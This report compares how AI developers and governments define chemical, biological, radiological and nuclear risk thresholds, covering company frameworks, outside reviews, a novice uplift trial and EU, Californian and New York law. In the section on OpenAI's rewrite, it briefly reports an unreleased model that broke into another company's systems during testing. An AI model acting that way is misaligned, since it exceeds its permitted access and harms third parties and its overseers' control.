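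The Governance Framework should be the easiest to apply because it gives examples, but the examples overlap. OpenAI lists troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step guidance "with specific parameters" under Tier 1. Under Tier 2 it lists information similar to talking to an expert, which leads to "accurate and successful troubleshooting". A model that can troubleshoot as well as a tutor fits both descriptions. The most natural reading puts help with ordinary problems in Tier 1 and help with problems that a non-specialist couldn't solve in Tier 2, so the cell-culture result alone would leave the model in Tier 1. A cautious employee could still argue for Tier 2 from the same page.

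Rightly, none of the four definitions treats the student's question as a danger. They also show why even the highest score on a test of general laboratory skill can only be a warning sign.

### How the definitions have changed

Anthropic built its original policy of September 2023 on what it calls "if-then" commitments. If a model gained certain capabilities, such as biological knowledge that could help to create dangerous weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The October 2024 edition used thresholds to define the conditions more clearly, but relaxed some testing rules. For instance, Anthropic dropped a fixed safety buffer because it could not reliably predict how far a model was from a threshold.

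Detailed rules had also proved hard to keep in the policy's first year. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from that year, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal danger. The missing techniques matter more for a CBRN threshold, because a test that underestimates a model's ability can wrongly place the model below the threshold.

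In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs". This was unusual because the Seoul ministers had mentioned only non-state actors and most public discussion concerned terrorists. The current chemical and biological thresholds do not mention states, although a government laboratory could be one of the well-resourced teams in CB-2.

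Anthropic completely rewrote its safety framework in version 3.0, in February 2026, then changed the threshold for novel weapons again in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026. It said the later change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern", meaning the route to harm that worried it. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a third-party record of changes to company documents, the earlier text focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new text, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist.

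The newer CB-2 is more precise because it includes a baseline, a comparison for severity and a description of the team. It also seems harder to cross. A company might decide that fairly modest assistance to a team was enough, but replacing a scarce specialist is a demanding standard on any reading. According to the record, Anthropic considers the change a clarification, not a substantive revision. However, Anthropic writes in its own list of changes that the update "revises our threshold".

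OpenAI has rewritten its definition less often. In April 2025 it cut the number of levels from four to two and defined High in terms of novices and the tools available in 2021. It added the tiers a year later. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The reasons for the rewrite concerned cyber capabilities and an unreleased model that broke into another company's systems during testing. The biological and chemical wording may therefore survive, but anyone who relies on it should check its date.

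At Seoul, the companies promised to publish changes to their approach and the reasons for them. Anthropic keeps a dated list of versions and publishes a copy with the changes marked for four of the eight versions up to 3.3, but not for the February 2026 rewrite. The reasons in the list are sometimes only a clause long, and there are none for the removal of radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Pausing and the Seoul promise

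The definition of a threshold matters most when a model crosses the threshold and the safeguards are inadequate. In paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model in that situation. Anthropic used to have a similar rule. Under version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

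Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore recommends strict standards for everyone but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

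At CB-1, Anthropic's own commitments differ little from its recommendation for the industry. It promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, which include special access for trusted users and software that screens conversations for weapons content. Anthropic expects these protections to meet the industry recommendation but does not guarantee this.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is larger at CB-2. It recommends that every developer make it unlikely that even well-funded attackers could steal a model or reliably bypass its safeguards. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting and responding to such threats. It could carry out this plan in full without meeting the standard it recommends for every developer.

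Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic has not yet matched them. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed CB-2 without crossing the research threshold would trigger neither promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice with the company.

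This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company decide when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and that this point need not be CB-2. It could also say that the danger to society depends on every model in use, so stopping alone might not reduce it. The Seoul wording allows the first reply, but Anthropic would then have to publish the point at which a chemical or biological risk does become intolerable, and the only chemical and biological thresholds in its policy are CB-1 and CB-2. The second reply is an argument, and maybe a good one, for changing the promise.

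OpenAI's rules are closer to the Seoul wording because they tie each level to safeguards. At the Critical level, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI itself sets the standard for lifting the halt, so the halt is less absolute than it sounds.

The only demonstration so far of how such a halt works involves cybersecurity, not biology. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August 2026 after finding that it might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. The rule slowed OpenAI down but still allowed it to go from a possible Critical rating to a release plan within weeks. The same rule applies to a Critical biological model.

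### The definitions in use

In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice create a biological threat, but it gave the model this rating and applied the safeguards for High as a precaution.

OpenAI has since said that its general practice in such ratings is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI is "unable to rule out" that it has, even without direct evidence. It also says that some of its tests can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above one. The working threshold is therefore lower than the written one, since safeguards begin once the tests can no longer show that a model is below it. This is prudent, and it makes vague words such as "meaningful" matter less. However, a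 High rating does not establish that a model helps novices to make weapons, and a better test could lower a model's rating without any change in the model.

Anthropic reached a similarly hedged conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026. It judged that the model had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessments. One reason was that the model gave specific, usable information that saved "even experts" a great deal of time. CB-1 is about people with basic training, so Anthropic was partly inferring the benefit to beginners from the benefit to experts. This is plausible, because advice that helps an expert may help a beginner more, but a beginner may also miss errors that an expert would notice.

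Whether a model crosses CB-2 depends heavily on the threshold's wording, as Claude Mythos 5 shows. In its June 2026 system card for the model (the safety report that comes with a release), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors, but that the model had not crossed CB-2. These findings are consistent under the current definition, because a model can give a strong team a lot of help and still be unable to replace one of the few hundred specialists the team would need.

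They would have been harder to reconcile under the earlier text, which focused on a model's help to expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic had replaced that text only the month before. The timing does not prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to accommodate the model. Testers often discover that a definition is vague only when they apply it, and the new wording does describe a distinct danger. Still, no outside body had to approve the change, and it came just when the old wording would have mattered most. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, its policy would have called for protections against a wider range of uses but would not have required a delay in release.

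## What outside reviews and uplift experiments show

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had made the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, and nine of those frameworks had a threshold covering biological weapons. Outside reviewers found that none of the twelve companies had clearly stated how much risk it would accept. A review of documents can't show whether AI models help people in a laboratory. The best public evidence on that is a 2025 randomised trial of beginners, and its result depends on how one measures success.

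### Which companies have published a framework

The table is current as of December 2025. It combines METR's running list of company documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with its comparison of published frameworks.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
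| Published another kind of document (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published neither (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Ten of the sixteen original signatories and two of the four that joined in February 2025 had therefore kept the promise. IBM had summarised how it already governs AI, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

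Two of the twelve companies published their frameworks late. An earlier copy of the list, from METR, has eleven published frameworks and includes NVIDIA among the companies still to publish. NVIDIA had published its framework by March 2025, according to METR (2025). It had joined the commitments only days before the deadline, the Paris summit, so it was at most a few weeks late.

The delay at xAI was longer. It had only a draft in February 2025, and the final version followed in August. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final text. In July, the company had released Grok 4, whose cybersecurity results exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

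At least two companies still had no framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, found none from Mistral or Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). The index does not cover the other four companies in the table's last row.

### How many frameworks have a CBRN threshold

METR counts nine frameworks with capability thresholds, and all nine cover biological weapons. They differ over the other three CBRN fields.

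| Fields covered in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| All four CBRN fields | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Biological and chemical | Meta, OpenAI |
| Biological only | G42, Magic |

Anthropic has since left the first group because it no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The count of nine is also generous, because Magic, which develops AI models for programming, calls its capability levels "illustrative", and xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize".

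Of the remaining three companies, Naver gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of misuse and NVIDIA lists CBRN among possible risks, but neither sets a capability threshold. Cohere focuses on harms such as malware and discrimination. Stelling and colleagues note that it explicitly leaves out radiological and nuclear risks because it considers research into them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". A company can therefore publish the promised framework without a threshold for any of the four kinds of weapon.

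Even the nine do not share a definition. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, is concerned about a person who knows only introductory biology. Microsoft has a "medium" level for models that help someone with a PhD develop a known weapon, a case that neither threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. Google DeepMind's baseline for comparison is a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model could fall below Meta's threshold just because a rival's model was equally helpful.

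### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They adapted their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

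For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means the company did not mention the subject, and 50% means it covered the subject moderately well but left important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published its reasons for each of the 780 scores (12 × 65), so a company that disagrees can see which sentence lowered its score.

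| Company | Overall score | Score for analysing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median overall score is only 18%, but the researchers call their standard aspirational, and nuclear engineers have had decades longer to develop their methods. It may be fairer to compare the frameworks with what AI companies already do. A framework that combined the best-scoring passage for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

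G42 placed third, but the researchers acknowledge that SaferAI, which assessed the frameworks, helped G42 write its own. This does not make the score wrong, but it gave G42 an obvious advantage.

### Risk tolerance and subjective words

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to express this as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. An invented example is "no more than one chance in a million per year that our model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people".

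No company came close to making such a statement. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each field. OpenAI scored 16% for defining severe harm in numbers, such as thousands of deaths, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI scored 13% with a lower figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define "heightened" or "severe".

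A company that states the severity but not the probability of the harm it considers unacceptable has only partly defined the risk it will accept. Two developers could publish identical definitions of a catastrophe, such as an attack with 1,000 deaths, yet one might release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to such an attack while the other insisted on no more than one in a million.

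The researchers make a similar complaint about thresholds. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on setting them in numbers, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI was more exact about AI systems that speed up AI research. One of its thresholds is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. It has no comparable figure for biology or chemistry.

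Some of this vagueness probably reflects gaps in the science. Combining the best available passages would score only 39% on risk analysis, against 75% on governance, where companies can borrow committees and audits from banks or airlines. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt known methods of governance, whereas adequate methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, and inventing a probability just to raise a company's score would not make anyone safer.

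### Unexplained revisions

During the study, Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks in ways that lowered some of their scores. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 described its CBRN thresholds in terms of "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent". Version 3.0 refers instead to "uplift in reference scenarios", so a reader who doesn't know the scenarios can't tell how much help a model must give to reach a threshold. The new version also lets the company justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

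xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes can have good reasons, since an early promise may turn out to be impractical and a company's internal practice may not have changed at all. Their objection is that neither company explained itself, so an outsider cannot distinguish a correction from a retreat.

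They contrast this with Anthropic, which gave a long public explanation in February 2026 when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic deserves credit for explaining that change, but it has still not explained why it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons.

### A second set of grades

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. For frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai and Alibaba had no framework but received a D-, partly because the experts credited them with dedicated safety teams.

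These experts broadly agreed with SaferAI. They found that thresholds were "rarely quantitative", that outsiders had little power to check or block decisions, and that several companies' promises to pause depended on what rivals do. Anthropic ranked first and OpenAI second in both reviews.

Many companies lost marks for vague thresholds in both reviews, but the reviews were not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's framework indicators and underlying evidence, although its own panel awarded the grades. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than a single review, but weaker than two independent reviews would provide.

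The reviewers disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. SaferAI placed Meta slightly ahead because its framework describes specific attack scenarios, but the institute's panel put Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch, an older tracker that also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. One expert on the institute's panel praised Meta's analysis of threats but called its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. A company's overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles CBRN risks.

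### The companies' case, and the limits of scoring documents

Companies have reasons for avoiding numerical thresholds. In its framework, as quoted by METR, Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while understanding of how to assess frontier AI is still developing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors use weaker safeguards.

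Microsoft's argument is reasonable, because a false number can mislead people more than an honest description. But a description can be specific without being numerical. Meta's framework, for example, describes a scenario in which small groups with little or moderate skill can "consistently execute" complex biological laboratory work. An outsider could at least design a test for that. The Forum's argument is about whether a company should act alone after a model crosses a threshold. Whatever the company decides about that, it can still state the threshold clearly.

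The reviewers themselves acknowledge that scoring documents also has limits. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present without judging whether it was wise, so a threshold set far too high could still score well. A developer could also break its commitments. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. Conversely, a company with excellent private tests but a short public policy would score badly.

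The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, up to 3.4. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was too small to mean much even before those updates.

### A randomised trial with beginners

Several of the thresholds concern what a person can do with a model's help. A company can gather evidence on this by testing the model alone, for example by having biologists write difficult questions and compare the model's answers with an expert's. But to measure uplift directly, it has to give the model to people and see how much better they perform than people without it.

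Automated tests of a model's own knowledge are cheaper and far more common than uplift trials. METR describes both in its summary of work on biological risk, and mentions that Anthropic ran both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with novices as participants in the uplift trials.

The most informative public trial took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one that could use AI models from mid-2025 and one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that stand in for more demanding work in biology. The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks.

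In the group with AI models, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the task, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group with only the internet. The difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered novices, and the trial gives no sign that the models helped them finish.

So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on its main measure, so it doesn't show that the models made no difference. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded instead of four, which would have been twice as many as in the other group, the result would still not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

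The researchers therefore pooled results from the separate tasks. The pooled estimate suggests that AI models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true figure, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might instead have made success less likely. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial.

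### Endpoint, user and baseline

The trial gives at least four answers to the question of whether AI models "lower barriers to entry", the phrase in the Hiroshima Code.

| Measure of success | Result | Did the models lower a barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core sequence | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | No sign of it |
| Succeeding at a typical task | About 1.4 times as likely with AI (0.74 to 2.62) | Probably, but the range includes no effect |
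| Growing cells successfully | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without | Perhaps, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance |
| Getting further through the steps of a task | 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task | Probably |

A company could cite the first row to support releasing a model, and a critic could cite the last row to oppose it. Both would be quoting the trial accurately, and both readings would fit the Code because the G7 never specified an endpoint. The Seoul ministers' phrase "meaningfully assist" is no easier to apply. Four novices finishing instead of five is plainly not meaningful assistance, but a gain of 13.5 percentage points in growing cells might be, if beginners usually fail at that step.

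The result is clearer for Meta's scenario. A completion rate of about 5% is far below "consistently", so the trial suggests that mid-2025 models had not enabled individual novices to meet that standard. But Meta's scenario involves small groups, and several people sharing the work might do better than one person.

The choice of user matters as much. Hong and colleagues tested novices, which fits the lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their results provide little evidence about Microsoft's PhD-level expert or the well-funded team in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. An expert could benefit more or less than a novice, and only another trial could show which.

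The novices without AI could use the internet as it was in 2025. This baseline is close to Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI. It is a little stricter than OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, because four more years of material had gone online. The Hiroshima Code, the Seoul commitments and the Ministerial Statement do not specify a baseline.

A trial cannot establish how much uplift is too much. Even if the true figure for a typical task were exactly 1.4, a company would still need a threshold to know whether to hold the model back. That threshold is a judgement about acceptable danger and has to come from a document. The novices also did not make a weapon, obtain restricted materials or avoid the police, so anyone who applies the result to a real attack has to make assumptions about each of those steps.

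### Newer models

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The Future of Life Institute found in the summer of 2026 that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in its index, and one of its experts called this "a big threat vector". The trial by Hong and colleagues describes what novices could do with models that are now more than a year old, so it is not grounds for reassurance about current ones.

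The lack of trials also affects how to read the companies' own ratings. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for ChatGPT agent is compatible with the trial. OpenAI asks whether it can rule out that a model helps novices, and an interval that reaches 2.62 does not rule that out, though a larger trial might.

Such a trial would be expensive. If 6.6% of novices finish without AI, researchers need about 320 people in each group, by the standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The total would be roughly four times the number Hong and colleagues recruited. Companies now release new models every few months, so a developer could easily replace the model being tested before a trial of that size reported its results.

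## Whether governments should write the definition

A trial can measure how much a model helps people, but someone still has to decide how much help is unacceptable. The European Union, California and New York have all legislated on CBRN risks from AI since the G7 published the Hiroshima Code. The two states set a level of harm, while the EU set a detailed procedure. In all three places, each company chooses the capability at which it will act.

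### Recital 110 of the EU AI Act

A recital is an explanatory paragraph in the preamble to an EU law. Judges use recitals to interpret the binding articles, but a recital creates no duty of its own. The official text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified". This almost certainly refers to the Hiroshima Code. After deliberate misuse and loss of control, the list gives the seven Hiroshima risks in the same order, ending with the chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". It also omits the same comma in "design acquisition", so the EU law repeats an error from the voluntary Code.

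The European drafters left out "including for non-state actors", so the recital does not indicate whom a model might help. They also dropped the cyber entry's reminder about defensive uses, so that entry, like the CBRN one, has no protection for legitimate work.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act contains the binding definition. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, must have a significant impact on the EU market and must be able to spread widely. The article mentions public health and security but not CBRN, so the G7's wording has legal weight only as a guide to what the article might cover.

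### The EU code of practice

A company can show that it meets the Act's duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission describes this code as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts drafted it, and Yoshua Bengio, who had said that the Seoul commitments would need regulation alongside them, chaired one of the working groups.

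The EU code's CBRN entry covers "attacks or accidents", whereas the G7 left open whether accidents count. Under the EU code, a model can create the risk by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the impact they achieve. The second criterion helps to cover a case that Anthropic and OpenAI leave out, that of a trained scientist who wants a known weapon, because it includes models that let such a person do much more damage.

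"Significantly" is no easier to measure than the Seoul ministers' "meaningfully". The drafters put more detail into the procedure, and a company that signs must follow these steps for CBRN:

1. It treats CBRN as a systemic risk and writes scenarios for how the harm might happen. It has no "as appropriate" exception to rely on.
2. It tests the model and estimates both the probability and the severity of harm.
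3. It defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
4. It explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.
5. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

The second step responds to a criticism from SaferAI's reviewers, who found that no framework stated what probability of catastrophe the company would accept. But a company may express its estimate in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely", so two companies could use the same word for different probabilities.

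The drafters were more exact about testing. Suitable evaluators include people with a PhD or three years of directly relevant work, and 20 business days is a reasonable minimum for most evaluations. Testers must try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could. Independent evaluators must also take part unless the model is similar to one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Human uplift trials are one listed method, but a company may choose others.

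Companies must "predetermine what levels of risk are acceptable", according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The EU therefore lets each company define acceptable risk, but regulates how the company writes and defends its definition.

### California and New York

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. One of the three kinds of incident it covers is a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

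"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, regardless of who receives it. The cell-culture tutor gives expert-level help with a routine skill, but not with a weapon, so it falls outside the definition. Oddly, the definition might also exclude a model that advises a beginner only as well as a competent student would, even though that advice could get the beginner much further than a search engine would.

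Of these laws, SB 53 also comes closest to setting a baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot claim this exception by pointing to a rival's chatbot, whereas Meta's "uniquely enable" wording allows that comparison. But the exception is about information, and much of a model's value lies in selecting, combining and correcting it. If a model assembles a plan from ten public papers, a court might have to decide whether the plan was already public in a similar form.

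New York eventually adopted the same definition, after starting with a higher casualty threshold. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to the National Law Review. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed the 100-person threshold in its December comparison.

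Later amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced its definition with California's wording, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the two states now define catastrophic risk identically and require the same frameworks and transparency reports. The amendments also seem to have removed the ban on deployment.

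California's figure had also been 100 in an earlier draft, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so legislators in both states halved the casualty figure during drafting. This shows that the figure is a political judgement about how much harm is catastrophic and that biologists could not have derived it from a test, though that does not make 50 a bad choice.

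The table sets the European and Californian texts against the seven-part checklist. New York's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's.

| Part of a definition | Recital 110 and the AI Act | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | The same models | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
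| Hazard or knowledge covered | All four CBRN fields | All four, including accidents and related materials | Weapons in all four fields |
| Person helped | None named | "Malicious actors" | None named |
| Kind of help | Lowering barriers to weapons development, acquisition or use | Significantly lowering barriers or increasing impact | "Expert-level assistance" in creation or release |
| Baseline for comparison | None | None stated | Excludes information already public from sources other than foundation models |
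| Severity of harm | None for CBRN | None for CBRN | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who measures it, and how | Not stated in the recital | The company, usually with independent evaluators | The company, which must describe how it uses third parties |

None of these texts identifies which knowledge within the four fields is hazardous. California's comes closest, but it only excludes some of what is already public.

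California's law covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing, so, unlike under the Seoul commitments, a model stays covered after its rivals improve. But a smaller model is never covered, even if it is just as useful to an attacker. The state's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A specialised biological model would also fall outside the law, which applies only to models that developers train on broad data and design for general use.

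### OpenAI's response to the new laws

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules, and CIO Dive described it the same way. The document shows what one company changed in its definition when the law required it to.

OpenAI copied the EU code's CBRN entry almost word for word, mainly replacing "This includes" with "such as by". It took its figures for severe harm from California's SB 53, but it mentions only "fatalities", while the law also counts serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed none would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI presents the figure as one example of severe harm, so it may not have meant to exclude such an attack, and its wording cannot change the law in any case.

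The upper two capability tiers barely differ from the High and Critical levels of a year earlier. The new heading covers accidents and all four CBRN fields, but those tiers describe only the creation of chemical and biological threats, so they leave out a model that might cause an accident at a chemical plant.

OpenAI explains the nuclear gap by saying that the subject cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting. The EU code addresses this difficulty by listing "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its methods, meaning tests that stand in for the secret subject. A proxy would give a rough answer, which may be better than none. The EU code treats CBRN as one risk, so OpenAI could argue that measurable tiers for two of the four fields are enough. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

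The same thing happened with manipulation, another of the four risks that the EU code specifies. OpenAI gave it a heading but called its approach "exploratory" and set no tiers. A law can make a company add a risk category sooner than the company can measure the risk.

OpenAI also warns that its older Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" from the one it gives regulators. It explains that the framework is meant to advance the science and reflect the company's changing practices, including where they go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with legal definitions in separate documents. In both cases the legal definition has not replaced the company's own, though two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

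### The case for leaving the definition to developers

Companies can change a threshold faster than a legislature can. SB 53 took almost nine months to go from proposal to law in 2025, and Anthropic revised its policy at least twice in that time. The evidence can also change quickly. According to a California State Senate press release, a working group wrote in a report commissioned by the state's governor that evidence of CBRN risks from novices using AI had grown even since its March 2025 draft. Microsoft made a similar point when it defended qualitative thresholds as more flexible.

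California's law illustrates the problem. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but it need not do so for the definition of catastrophic risk. If "expert-level assistance" turns out to be the wrong test for biology, the legislature will have to notice the mistake and amend the definition.

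The speed of AI development is a good argument against writing test scores into a statute. It is a weaker argument against setting a level of harm, because the number of deaths a society finds intolerable does not change when a new model comes out. A legislature could also delegate the details to an agency, which could revise them without a new law.

Developers can also test their models, including versions without safeguards, before anyone else sees them. They know how they trained a model and what it tends to get wrong. The EU's drafters accepted this and gave companies the first duty to test, but also asked them to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company's advantage comes largely from controlling access to the model, and it can share that access. Even if a company is best placed to measure a model's abilities, it isn't necessarily the best judge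 of how much danger the public should accept.

OpenAI itself says the essential knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so a government could write a better test than any company. Governments might reasonably lead on nuclear risk even if companies still write the first draft of the definition for biology.

The remaining argument is that a public list of dangerous knowledge would help attackers. California's legislators took this concern seriously enough to let companies redact published documents to protect public safety or national security, and the EU code allows similar removals. But most of the danger is in one row of the checklist. Disclosing that a threshold concerns beginners, a 2021 baseline and more than 50 casualties does not show anyone how to carry out an attack.

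Some lists of dangerous materials are already public. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes published schedules of chemicals, and OpenAI measures novel threats against a class of agents that a US health agency recognises. A list of the particular facts or techniques that would-be attackers lack would be far more sensitive. A government or company that wrote such a list would have good reason to keep it secret.

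### The case against

In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators accepted that major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all developers reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". This was their main reason for acting, and they wanted reporting to be mandatory, standardised and objective. The frameworks support the complaint about consistency, since even the nine with biological thresholds in December 2025 did not share a definition.

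State senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, argued in a statement, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, that the largest companies should have to write safety protocols for severe risks such as help with bioweapons. They warned that the time for action "may close soon". Their argument supports a legal duty to have a protocol, but it does not establish that legislators should write the threshold inside it, and New York's final law does not set one.

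Some advocates want a stricter minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Californian law has no requirement to mitigate catastrophic risk "in any way", which is slightly too strong. A large developer must publish how it applies safeguards and then comply with its own framework, so it has to provide any safeguards it promises, though it can promise very little. The law may even encourage vagueness, because the state can now enforce a firm commitment more easily than a sentence containing "may".

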